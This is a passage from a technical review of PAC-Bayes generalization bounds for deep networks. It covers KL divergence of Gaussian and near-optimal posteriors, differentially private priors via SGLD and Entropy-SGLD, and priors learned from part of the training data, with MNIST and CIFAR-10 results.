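The certificate for the 600-unit network is 12.7 percentage points above the stochastic network's test error, and nearly all of the difference comes from the KL divergence, which is 5,144 nats. If the divergence were zero and the training error stayed at 2.8%, the theorem would certify a risk of about 3.3%. Halving the divergence would lower the certificate from 16.1% to about 11%, and a certificate of 5% would require a divergence of about 300 nats. Later researchers have examined several possible reasons why the divergence is so large.

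The 2017 procedure adjusts a separate variance for every weight, which suggests that the bound is low because the optimizer gives more noise to the weights that tolerate it. Pitas (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, using versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten, five and two classes. His simplest posterior gave every weight the same noise as the prior, so the only penalty was the squared distance between the trained weights and the prior's mean. On MNIST, the bounds were poor when the prior was centred on zero and informative when it was centred on the random initialization. Optimizing the individual variances after that added little or nothing, so most of the improvement came from the short distance between the initial and trained weights. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous with every prior and posterior he tried.

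Pitas kept the means at their trained values, so his comparison leaves out whatever Dziugaite and Roy gained by moving them. His results also suggest that gradient descent had not found good variances. The loss is roughly quadratic near the trained weights, and a formula gives the best variances for a quadratic loss. Using this formula improved the MNIST bounds by 5 to 10% compared with gradient descent, so separate variances can help. These figures are estimates, since he drew only 100 or 1,000 networks for each bound. The formal correction would be 19 percentage points for 100 draws or 6 for 1,000, but he regarded it as a technicality.

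**Independence between weights.** Even with the best variance for each weight, independent noise cannot follow flat directions in which many weights change together. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. In *Dissecting Hessian*, the posterior's noise followed the directions of an approximate Hessian for each layer, and the optimization procedure was otherwise the same. The bound fell from 15.4% to 12.0% for the 600-unit network and from 19.2% to 14.6% for two layers of 600 units. It fell more on the standard ten-class problem, from 41.7% to 21.5% for a network with two layers of 200 units.

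*Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) also reports tighter bounds on ten-class MNIST when the posterior includes correlations between weights. Pitas obtained tighter bounds when he allowed correlations among the weights that feed into the same unit. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes a bound that is calculated directly from the Hessian and is informative for small networks on MNIST. In that calculation, the training data strongly constrain only a limited number of combinations of weights, and the posterior spreads out along the rest.

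A posterior need not be Gaussian. For one common version of the bound, the best posterior is the prior reweighted by exp(−m × training loss), known as a Gibbs distribution. It is hard to sample weights from, and its KL divergence has no simple formula. In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) approximated both the samples and the divergence for small networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights by simulating a particle moving across the loss surface, so that it visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability. To estimate the KL divergence, they sampled from a series of distributions leading gradually from the prior to the posterior and added up the average loss under each.

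For a network with 20 hidden units that classified digits as odd or even, the bound was 16.4% with independent Gaussian noise and 10.8% with the near-optimal posterior. For a ten-class network with 118,000 weights, the Gaussian bound was 20.7% and the near-optimal posterior's was 17.6%. Doubling the odd-or-even training set from 30,000 to 60,000 images lowered the near-optimal posterior's bound from 13.4% to 10.8%, while the Gaussian bound rose slightly, from 16.0% to 16.4%.

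In these experiments, the posterior with the lower bound also gave a more accurate network. On the odd-or-even task, the near-optimal posterior had almost twice the KL divergence of the Gaussian one, but its test error was 4.2% rather than 9.3%. On the main estimate, the bound fell about as much as the test error, so the gap between them hardly changed, from 7.1 points with the Gaussian posterior to 6.7 with the near-optimal one. For the ten-class network, the gap grew from 8.7 to 10.7 points. A more optimistic estimate, which is valid only as the number of samples becomes very large, shows the gap shrinking on both tasks, and Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the KL divergence.

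None of these near-optimal values is a true certificate, because successive draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are not independent and nobody can fully verify that the sampler has reached the intended distribution. The chains passed the usual diagnostic checks, and a more conservative calculation also gave bounds below the Gaussian posterior's in every case. The size of the advantage on large networks is unknown. *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023) reports that Gaussian posteriors came closer to the optimum as depth increased, but it compared only networks with one and two hidden layers, and the task changed from two classes to ten at the same time.

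*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) instead attributes the effect of depth to each layer amplifying the noise from the layers before it. Its central proposition is that, for a posterior with equal noise on every weight, the noise must shrink in proportion to W to the power −(L − 1) to keep the outputs of a network with L layers of width W nearly unchanged. By this rule, going from one hidden layer of 600 units to three would reduce the tolerable noise by a factor of 360,000 and add about 12.8 nats per weight to the KL divergence. In Dziugaite and Roy's table, the KL divergence per weight falls from 0.011 to 0.007 nats. This does not contradict the proposition, because their posterior has different noise on different weights, but amplification on that scale cannot be what made their bounds loose.

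**Symmetries.** Centring the prior on the initialization deals with the ordering of the units, but not with the rescaling of weights in ReLU networks, which changes the KL divergence without changing the network's outputs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence, alternating between odd and even layers. The resulting KL divergence is a valid penalty because the rescaled prior and posterior describe the same random functions as the originals. The rescaling typically halved the bounds and made some vacuous ones informative.

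To estimate how much a better prior could help, Pitas also chose the prior's variances using the training data, which makes the bound invalid. The MNIST bounds improved by another 5 to 10% but were still far from tight, and the CIFAR-10 bounds remained vacuous. He left the prior's mean at the random initialization, which contains no information about the images, so the KL divergence still included the full distance the weights had moved during training.

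## Training with noise and differential privacy

A prior centred on better weights than the random initial ones would reduce the KL divergence. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows the prior to depend on the distribution that produced the training sample, but not on the sample itself. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) therefore choose the prior from the data using a procedure that depends very little on any single example. The prior then mostly reflects the distribution, and the bound should still hold after a small correction. They measure this dependence with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a data set.

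### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one example can alter the output of a randomized algorithm A. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

P(A(S) is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in B).

A smaller ε sets a stricter limit. With ε = 0.0327, the value in Dziugaite and Roy's main MNIST experiments, replacing one image changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 3.3%. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the more common definition, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side. They also state the post-processing property, which says that anything computed from a private output without looking at the data again is just as private. A prior is therefore private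 if its centre is private.

A private algorithm cannot overfit much, because replacing one training example changes the network's average error on any given example by at most a factor of e^ε. A training example z and a fresh example z′ come from the same distribution, so the network's average error on z′ equals the average error on z of a network trained with z′ in place of z. The average risk is therefore at most e^ε times the average training error. On random two-class labels the risk is 50%, so with ε = 0.0327 the training error must average at least 48.4%, and the network cannot memorize the labels.

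Dziugaite's thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), describes differential privacy as a very strong form of stability. It limits how much one example can change the whole distribution of outputs, while uniform stability limits only how much one example can change the loss.

### The price of a private prior

A PAC-Bayes bound must hold with high probability, not just on average. An algorithm that chooses the prior after seeing the sample could choose one for which the bound fails. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proved that, for an ε-private algorithm, this failure is at most e^k times as likely as with a prior independent of the sample, apart from a small extra probability. Replacing all m examples one at a time gives k = εm. Their sharper result gives a k of about ε²m/2, plus a smaller term.

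To compensate, one starts with a failure probability smaller by the factor e^k. This adds k to the logarithm in the bound, and Dziugaite and Roy obtain

kl(q ‖ p) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(4√m/δ)) / m + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/2m),

where P is now a prior that a private algorithm chose using all the training data. Their companion paper, *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2018), uses an earlier version in which privacy costs about 2ε². With 60,000 images and ε = 0.0327, the cost is 0.0021 in the earlier version and 0.0007 in the later one. In the 2017 experiment, the KL term for the 600-unit network was 0.094, so a private prior is worth its price if it removes even a small part of the KL divergence.

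These terms raise the certificate by more than they add to the penalty. For a training error of 2%, a penalty of 0.0021 raises the certificate to about 3.1%, even if the KL divergence is zero.

### SGLD: stochastic gradient descent with added noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, adds Gaussian noise to every step of SGD:

w ← w − η × (slope of the loss on a batch) + √(2η/τ) × (standard Gaussian noise).

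Here η is the step size and τ is the inverse temperature. A small τ means a lot of noise, and as τ grows the noise vanishes, leaving ordinary SGD. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the run is long enough, the distribution of the weights approaches a Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−τ × training loss).

A single draw from that distribution is differentially private. If the loss on one example varies within a range of length Δ, replacing one of m examples changes the average loss by at most Δ/m. The exponent then changes by at most τΔ/m, and so does the logarithm of the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The draw is therefore private with ε = 2τΔ/m. This requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Dziugaite and Roy keep the network's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. Their Entropy-SGD paper uses a range of 1.8%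 to 98.2%, which caps the loss at 4.

SGLD only approximates a Gibbs distribution, and an algorithm whose output distribution is close to a private one is not necessarily private. Dziugaite and Roy prove that the bound still holds if the prior's centre is close to one that a private algorithm could have chosen, with an extra term that shrinks as the two centres get closer.

They tested the idea on ten-class MNIST in two stages. They first ran SGLD at τ = 1,000 and centred a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights. They then gradually reduced the noise and continued training with a penalty on moving away from that centre. The table compares their bound with an earlier one by Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor, whose complexity penalty depends only on τ and the number of examples.

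| τ in the second stage | Test error | Bound with private prior | Lever and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | vacuous |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | vacuous |

Less noise gave a more accurate network and a weaker guarantee. Some of this weakening comes from how the KL divergence was estimated. The estimate uses the average of exp(−τ × training loss) over the prior, and at large τ (low noise) a few rare draws with low loss dominate this average. A sample of 100,000 draws tends to miss them, which makes the estimated divergence too high. This error doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it exaggerates how quickly the guarantee weakens as noise decreases.

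### Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior

Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues designed Entropy-SGD to find flat minima. Instead of the training loss L(w), it maximizes the local entropy

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−τ [L(w′) + (γ/2) ‖w′ − w‖²]) dw′,

which is large when many weight settings w′ near w have a low loss. The constant γ determines how near they have to be. The slope of F points from w toward the average of such settings, and Entropy-SGD estimates this average with a short inner run of SGLD.

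Dziugaite and Roy prove that this procedure minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound. For a fixed prior P, the posterior Q that minimizes τ × training loss + KL(Q ‖ P) is the Gibbs posterior, and the minimum is −ln(average of exp(−τL) under P). If P is a Gaussian centred on w with variance 1/(τγ) for each weight, this minimum equals −F(w) plus a constant. Maximizing the local entropy therefore means searching for the prior centre that gives the lowest bound when each prior is paired with its best posterior. The 2017 procedure instead held the prior's centre fixed and searched for a posterior.

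Entropy-SGD uses the training data to choose the prior, which violates the theorem's condition and makes the bound it minimizes invalid. In practice, Entropy-SGD overfitted on two-class MNIST with random labels whenever the thermal noise, √(2/τ), was 0.005 or less. Chaudhari and colleagues suggested 0.0001 for MNIST. They argued that the local entropy is smoother than the training loss, and hence more stable, but their analysis left out this reduction in the noise. Dziugaite and Roy calculate that the reduction makes the relevant smoothness constant roughly a million to a hundred million times worse.

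### Entropy-SGLD and its results

Entropy-SGLD adds noise to the outer steps as well. One step works as follows:

1. Start a copy of the weights at w and run 20 steps of SGLD on it, with a pull back toward w. Keep a running average of the positions it visits.
2. Move w a small distance toward that average.
3. Add Gaussian noise to w. Entropy-SGD omits this step.

After training, w is the centre of the prior, and the classifier is the Gibbs posterior around it. The outer loop approximates a distribution, and an exact draw from that distribution would be differentially private with ε = 2βτΔ/m, where β is the outer loop's inverse temperature. For MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy set β = 1 and τ = √m ≈ 245, which gives ε = 0.0327. The thermal noise is then about 0.09, which is 900 times the value Chaudhari and colleagues suggested.

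On the two-class task, a convolutional network with 127,000 weights had a test error of about 2% and a bound of about 3%, both lower than for any of the stochastic networks from 2017. By the calculation above, privacy alone accounts for most of the gap between 2% and 3%, so the KL divergence must have been close to zero. Plain SGLD at the same level of privacy had a test error about 3 percentage points higher. On random labels, Entropy-SGLD did not overfit even after thousands of epochs.

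On the ten-class task, the test error was 3 to 8% and the bounds were just over 3 points higher. A fully connected network trained on random labels overfitted by about 2 points after 1,000 epochs and then stopped. The convolutional network overfitted by less than 1 point. However, the test errors on true labels were 5 to 10 times those of SGD.

CIFAR-10 required much weaker privacy. The best configuration had a training error of about 6%, a test error of about 19% and a bound of about 32%. Its settings imply ε = 0.32, ten times the MNIST value, so the privacy term in the bound is 2ε² = 0.205. With a training error of 6%, this term alone gives a bound of 32%.

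### Why the bounds are optimistic

All these bounds assume that SGLD has converged to the distribution it approximates. The theorem includes an extra term for the remaining distance, but nobody can measure that distance for a real network, so Dziugaite and Roy leave the term out. They call the resulting bounds optimistic and say they show what might be possible after a major advance in private optimization. Unlike the 16.1% bound from 2017, their values for Entropy-SGLD are therefore not certificates.

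To guard against poor convergence, they ran SGLD far longer than it appeared to need, for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, and checked whether test errors exceeded the bounds, which almost never happened. This check can detect only gross failures, since a loose bound can hide a moderate lack of convergence.

On CIFAR-10, using the later version of the theorem instead of the earlier one lowers the privacy term from 0.205 to about 0.053 and the bound from 32% to about 17%, which is below the measured test error of 19%. The published figures are rounded, but a valid bound should rarely be below the test error, so SGLD had probably not converged well enough to provide the assumed privacy.

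Later theory has not closed this gap. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, estimate that existing convergence guarantees would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ for a network with 392,500 weights, even under favourable assumptions. They consider steps this small impossible in practice.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and certification?

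Entropy-SGLD learned much more slowly than Entropy-SGD and ended with a higher test error, but it had far stronger guarantees. Dziugaite and Roy suspected an unavoidable trade-off among fast learning, low excess risk (risk above the lowest achievable) and a result that can be certified. They also offered a less pessimistic explanation, that differential privacy is stricter than generalization requires.

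One of their results supports the second explanation. With a thermal noise of 0.01, Entropy-SGD had low error on true labels and hardly overfitted on random ones, although SGD was more accurate. Even with private outer steps at β = 1, that noise level would give an ε of about 2.7 and a bound of at least 97%. The procedure generalized in both cases, but the privacy-based bound was too loose to prove it.

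**Private training since 2018.** Most researchers now use DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the result. Its privacy guarantee holds after any number of steps, whether or not training has converged. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend comparing methods at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, which covers the usual range, but these values are far too large for the PAC-Bayes bound. Even with no training errors and a KL divergence of zero, the ε²/2 term gives a bound of 39% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 3. This theorem also does not cover DP-SGD, which satisfies only the definition with the added constant.

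Despite these looser limits, accuracy is still well below what ordinary training achieves. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, without pretraining. Its own method reaches 82.96% but protects only the images, not their labels, which is weaker privacy than the PAC-Bayes theorem requires. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64 to 73% for its method, which protects both images and labels. On ImageNet at ε = 8, the best result that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites is 39.2%. The same paper reports 83.6% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 for a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from having to learn everything privately.

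**Stability and training time.** Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved in 2015 that SGD is uniformly stable under certain smoothness conditions, but their bound loosens with every step. Dziugaite notes that after only a few steps the resulting risk bound exceeds 50%, which is trivial for two classes. Noisy training can avoid this apparent trade-off between training time and certification.

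Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound that holds at every moment of training and does not require convergence. They study Langevin dynamics with infinitely small steps and either light regularization or bounded weights. The KL divergence between the current distribution of the weights and the Gibbs distribution can never increase during training, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. If the weights start from a suitable prior, it follows that their divergence from that prior is never more than τ × L₀, where L₀ is the average initial loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average generalization gap is then at most

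√((τL₀ + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This bound depends on the noise level but not on the training time or the number of weights. With ten classes, an initial loss of ln 10, 60,000 examples and τ = 3,000, it limits the gap to 24 percentage points. At τ = 100,000, which means less noise, the bound is vacuous. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, SGLD had a test error of 12% at τ = 3,000 and 6% at τ = 100,000. Accuracy and certification therefore still conflict, because reducing the noise lowers the test error but weakens the bound.

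**Bounds that depend on the labels.** The limits from differential privacy, uniform stability and Harel and colleagues' formula are the same for true and random labels. They must become vacuous once the noise is low enough for a network to fit random labels. Maurer and colleagues avoid this by calculating the KL divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the training errors at higher noise levels:

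KL = ∫ (average training loss at t − average training loss at τ) dt, for t from 0 to τ.

Ujváry and colleagues used the same identity to estimate near-optimal bounds. The integral is small if the loss falls quickly while the noise is still high. On two-class MNIST with 8,000 true labels, the training error had fallen from 50% to 17% by τ = 500. With random labels, the loss stays high until the noise is much lower, so the integral is large.

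With this method, a fully connected network trained by SGLD on ten-class MNIST had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%. For a convolutional network, the figures were 1.8% and 20.3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had trained the same architectures to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound, with priors that did not depend on the data. Their lowest bounds were 31.6% for the fully connected network, with a test error of 9.2%, and 21.7% for the convolutional network, with a test error of 5.1%. Standard noisy training gave both lower test errors and lower bounds, contrary to a strict trade-off between the two.

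The comparison is uneven, however, because only Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' values are certificates. Maurer and colleagues correct for imperfect sampling by training the same network on random labels, where the error rate of guessing is known. They scale the estimated divergence until the bound reaches that rate, then apply the same factor to the estimate for the true labels. They justify this correction only for a simple linear model in the limit of low noise. Their results make it less likely that accuracy and certification conflict in principle, but do not provide a rigorous way to achieve both. Choosing the prior on one part of the data and evaluating the bound on the rest requires neither privacy nor convergence.

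## Priors learned from part of the data

The idea of learning a prior from part of the data goes back to a 2007 paper by Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor. Around 2020, researchers began using such priors for deep networks, and certificates on MNIST fell from about 30% to about 3%.

### How the split works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Reserve m₂ of the n training examples for certification, and train an ordinary network on the others.
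2. Centre the prior on that network's weights, with the same amount of noise on every weight.
3. Start the posterior at the prior, and train it on all n examples by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound.
4. Draw many networks from the posterior, measure their average error q₂ on the reserved examples, and calculate the certificate from it.

The certificate is the largest p that satisfies

kl(q₂ ‖ p) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m₂/δ)) / m₂,

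a form that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives for m₂ of at least 8. The bound is valid because only the posterior depends on the reserved examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to learn a predictor and to certify it tightly. If the posterior hardly moves from the prior, however, the certificate is close to an ordinary test-set bound, and Picard-Weibel (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, calls such cases "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

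The drawback of the split is that the penalty is now divided by m₂ instead of n. Suppose that the stochastic network errs on 2% of the reserved examples and the KL divergence is zero. With δ = 0.025, the certificate is 2.4% for 30,000 reserved examples and 3.2% for 3,000. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) uses the other examples to help bound the risk too. It writes the posterior's risk as a fraction of the prior's risk plus the remaining difference. The reserved examples bound the difference, and earlier data bound the prior's risk. The same step can be repeated through a sequence of priors.

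### Why the best prior may have to use the data

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a prior learned from part of the sample can give an informative bound where even the ideal prior chosen without the sample gives a vacuous one. Someone who knew the distribution that produced the sample could choose that ideal prior, so learning a prior from the sample is more than a substitute for knowing the distribution.

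Their argument uses a linear form of the bound. For a number β between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ q/β + (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

Among priors that do not depend on the sample, the one with the lowest expected KL divergence therefore gives the lowest expected bound for a given training procedure. This prior is the average of the posteriors that the procedure would produce over all possible samples, and Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior. Its expected KL divergence equals the mutual information I(w; S), which measures how much the weights w reveal about the sample S.

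Now let the prior use m of the examples, S₁. The best such prior has an expected KL divergence of I(w; S | S₁), which is what the weights reveal about the sample beyond S₁. If the error rate is the same on the remaining examples as on the whole sample, the split lowers the expected bound when

I(w; S)/n − I(w; S | S₁)/(n − m) > (ln(1/δ)/n) × m/(n − m).

The right-hand side is small unless the prior uses most of the data. If the information were spread evenly over the examples, the left-hand side would be zero and the split would slightly loosen the bound. The split helps when the examples in S₁ have more influence on the weights than the rest.

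Dziugaite and colleagues construct such a case by modifying Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, in which the weights store noise as well as the signal. The classifier makes one pass through 100 examples, with a step size of 1/t for the t-th example. Since the t-th example adds variance proportional to 1/t², the first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance that the sample adds to the weights. The oracle prior gives a bound of about 110%, whereas a prior that uses those 24 examples gives one of about 15%.

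This example is constructed and concerns the expected value of one form of the bound. To look for the same effect in neural networks, Dziugaite and colleagues ran SGD once on all the data and once on only an initial part. Both runs started from the same weights and saw the same examples first. They measured the squared distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the number of examples left for the bound. The best share of data for the prior was above 20% for a fully connected network on MNIST and between 0 and 10% for a small convolutional network. They also approximated the oracle by adding fresh examples to the prior's training data, but this no longer helped once the prior used 40% of the sample.

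With these priors, they obtained a bound of about 11% on MNIST for a posterior centred on the weights found by SGD, compared with 46% for the best earlier bound of that kind. The bound loosened as SGD ran longer, and they suggested that the extra training moves the weights in ways the prior cannot predict. They wanted to understand SGD, not to improve its accuracy.

### Three training objectives

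In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compare three objectives. With q for the surrogate loss of the stochastic network and B for the penalty, (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n, they are:

- **classic:** q + √(B/2)
- **quad:** (√(q + B/2) + √(B/2))²
- **lambda:** q/(1 − λ/2) + B/(λ(1 − λ/2))

The classic objective is the square-root form used in 2017. The quad objective replaces Pinsker's inequality with kl(q ‖ p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is tighter when the risk is below 25%. The lambda objective follows from the same inequality as quad but adds a number λ between 0 and 2 that sets the balance between loss and penalty. The optimizer alternates between adjusting λ and adjusting the posterior.

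At the best λ, the lambda and quad objectives are equal, so any difference in their results must come from how the optimizer adjusts λ. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started λ at 1, but the best value for a learned prior on MNIST would be about 0.4. A higher λ puts less weight on the KL divergence, which may explain why the lambda objective usually produced lower test errors and looser certificates than quad.

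The surrogate loss is cross-entropy, with predicted probabilities below 0.00001 set to 0.00001 and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final certificates use the exact form of the bound, with the same number of draws and confidence level as the 2017 experiment. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, kept the prior network from overfitting but was unnecessary for the posterior.

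For comparison, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same architectures and optimizer, also with dropout. They tuned these networks on a validation set of 4% of the training data for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, and tuned the stochastic networks by choosing the settings that gave the lowest certificate. To keep the comparison simple, they omitted batch normalization, data augmentation and weight decay. The ordinary networks are therefore a fair baseline for comparing the training objectives, but ordinary training can do better on CIFAR-10.

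### Results on MNIST

The learned priors used half of the 60,000 training images.

| Network | Prior | Objective | Certificate | Test error | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random | quad | 31.6% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| | random | lambda | 32.8% | 7.3% | |
| | random | classic | 33.0% | 14.1% | |
| | learned | quad | 2.8% | 2.0% | |
| | learned | lambda | 3.5% | 2.0% | |
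| | learned | classic | 2.8% | 2.3% | |
| Convolutional | random | quad | 21.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| | learned | quad | 1.6% | 1.0% | |
| | learned | lambda | 1.9% | 1.1% | |
| | learned | classic | 1.7% | 1.2% | |

The choice of prior matters far more than the choice of objective. For the fully connected network with the quad objective, learning the prior reduced the KL divergence from about 8,300 nats to about 60 or less. But most of the learning happened before the bound was used in training. The fully connected network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 2.0%, and the convolutional one had 1.0%. Training with the quad objective changed neither figure.

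Dziugaite and colleagues independently obtained similar results for a fully connected network of the same size. With a random prior, the test error was 11.6% and the bound 30.3%. With a prior learned from 70% of the data, the test error was 2.2% and the bound 3.1%. These results also cast doubt on the much lower figures in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári, 2019), which reported a test error of 1.4% and a bound of 2.3% with a random prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce those figures even after corresponding with Rivasplata and colleagues. The later paper by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, including Rivasplata and Szepesvári, gives a test error of 9.2% and a bound of 31.6%.

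### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used convolutional networks with about 6, 10 and 13 million weights. The table shows the results when they learned the prior from 70% of the data.

| Layers | Objective | Certificate | Test error | Test error, prior's centre | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | quad | 25.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% | 19.5% |
| | lambda | 31.3% | 20.8% | | |
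| | classic | 23.8% | 21.6% | | |
| 13 | quad | 18.3% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| | lambda | 21.8% | 15.4% | | |
| | classic | 17.6% | 15.9% | | |
| 15 | quad | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| | lambda | 21.2% | 14.4% | | |
| | classic | 16.7% | 14.8% | | |

With 13 layers, the lambda objective misclassified about 25 fewer of the 10,000 test images than ordinary training. With 15 layers, its error was slightly higher. Both differences are within the range of chance, so bound-based training roughly matched the plain baseline in these two cases. It was clearly worse with nine layers. It also did worse when the prior used only half the data, with test errors of 17.4 to 18.8% for the 13-layer networks.

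Dziugaite and colleagues report a larger gap. Their best stochastic ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, had a test error of about 20%, compared with about 16% for ordinary SGD, again without augmentation or weight decay. The bound on the stochastic network's error was about 23%.

The certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report for learned priors appear to be somewhat too low. For the convolutional MNIST network with the classic objective, they report a training error of 1.39% and a certificate of 1.66%. With 30,000 reserved images, the certificate would be 1.71% even if the KL divergence were zero. The reported values match the formula if the divisor is the size of the full training set instead of the reserved part. With the smaller divisor, the fully connected network's 2.8% becomes 2.9 to 3.2%, and the 15-layer network's 16.7% becomes 17.1 to 17.6%. The ranges reflect uncertainty about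 which divisor they used for the published KL figures. The correction can be larger where the KL divergence is larger, and could raise the 15-layer network's certificate with the lambda objective from 21.2% to about 27%.

### How much data to give the prior

Using more data for the prior produces a better starting network but leaves fewer examples for the certificate. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) varied the share of data used for the prior on six data sets. The table shows results for MNIST and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not.

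| Share of data for the prior | MNIST: certificate | MNIST: test error | Spambase: certificate | Spambase: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary training | none | 2.2% | none | 4.5% |

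On MNIST, using 90% of the data for the prior still leaves 6,000 examples for the certificate, so a large prior share does no harm. On Spambase, the same split leaves fewer than 400, and the certificate worsens, although the test error is slightly lower than with an even split. The stochastic networks' lowest test error equalled that of ordinary training on two of the six data sets and was higher on the other four.

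The number of weights made little difference once the network was large enough for the task. On MNIST, the certificate was 3.0% for a network with 179,000 weights and 2.9% for one with 2.4 million. A learned prior contains most of what a large network has learned, so the posterior can stay close to the prior.

Better ordinary training of the prior led to better certificates. With a quarter of the MNIST training set, and a tenth of that quarter used for the prior, the certificate was 11.0% and the test error was 7.4%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, lowered them to 6.5% and 4.1%. Training the prior on the quad objective gave worse certificates. The bounds were vacuous until Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term, and even then the certificate on Spambase was at least 18.6%, compared with 12.6% for ordinary training with dropout.

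### Choosing hyperparameters by their certificates

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested whether the certificate could replace the validation set that practitioners normally need to choose settings such as the learning rate. They trained a convolutional network with a learned prior more than 600 times on a tenth of MNIST, varying the prior's noise, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both stages. Runs with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, though test errors varied more among runs with high certificates. The relationship was weaker for the network at the centre of the posterior, which the certificate does not cover. In another experiment, lower certificates also went with lower test errors across fully connected networks of different depths and widths.

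With a learned prior and a small KL divergence, the certificate is mostly the error rate on the reserved examples plus a margin, so it should behave much like a validation error. It is less reliable for comparing candidates whose KL divergences differ. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the three objectives rank in opposite orders by certificate and by test error. The Classic objective has the lowest certificate and the highest test error, although the test errors differ by less than half a point.

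Choosing the best of many certificates requires the same kind of correction as choosing among several priors, but the correction is small. With 30,000 reserved examples and 1,000 combinations of settings, it adds about 0.0002 to the penalty.

### Weakening the KL penalty

If the KL term keeps the posterior too close to the prior, reducing the term's weight should lower the test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues multiplied the term by a small factor during training, which they give as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another, but used the full KL divergence to calculate the certificates. Their results are for the convolutional network on MNIST.

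| Prior | Objective | Certificate, full penalty | Test error, full penalty | Certificate, weakened penalty | Test error, weakened penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | quad | 21.7% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| | lambda | 22.0% | 4.0% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| | classic | 22.8% | 8.7% | 28.5% | 3.4% |
| Learned | quad | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| | lambda | 1.9% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| | classic | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

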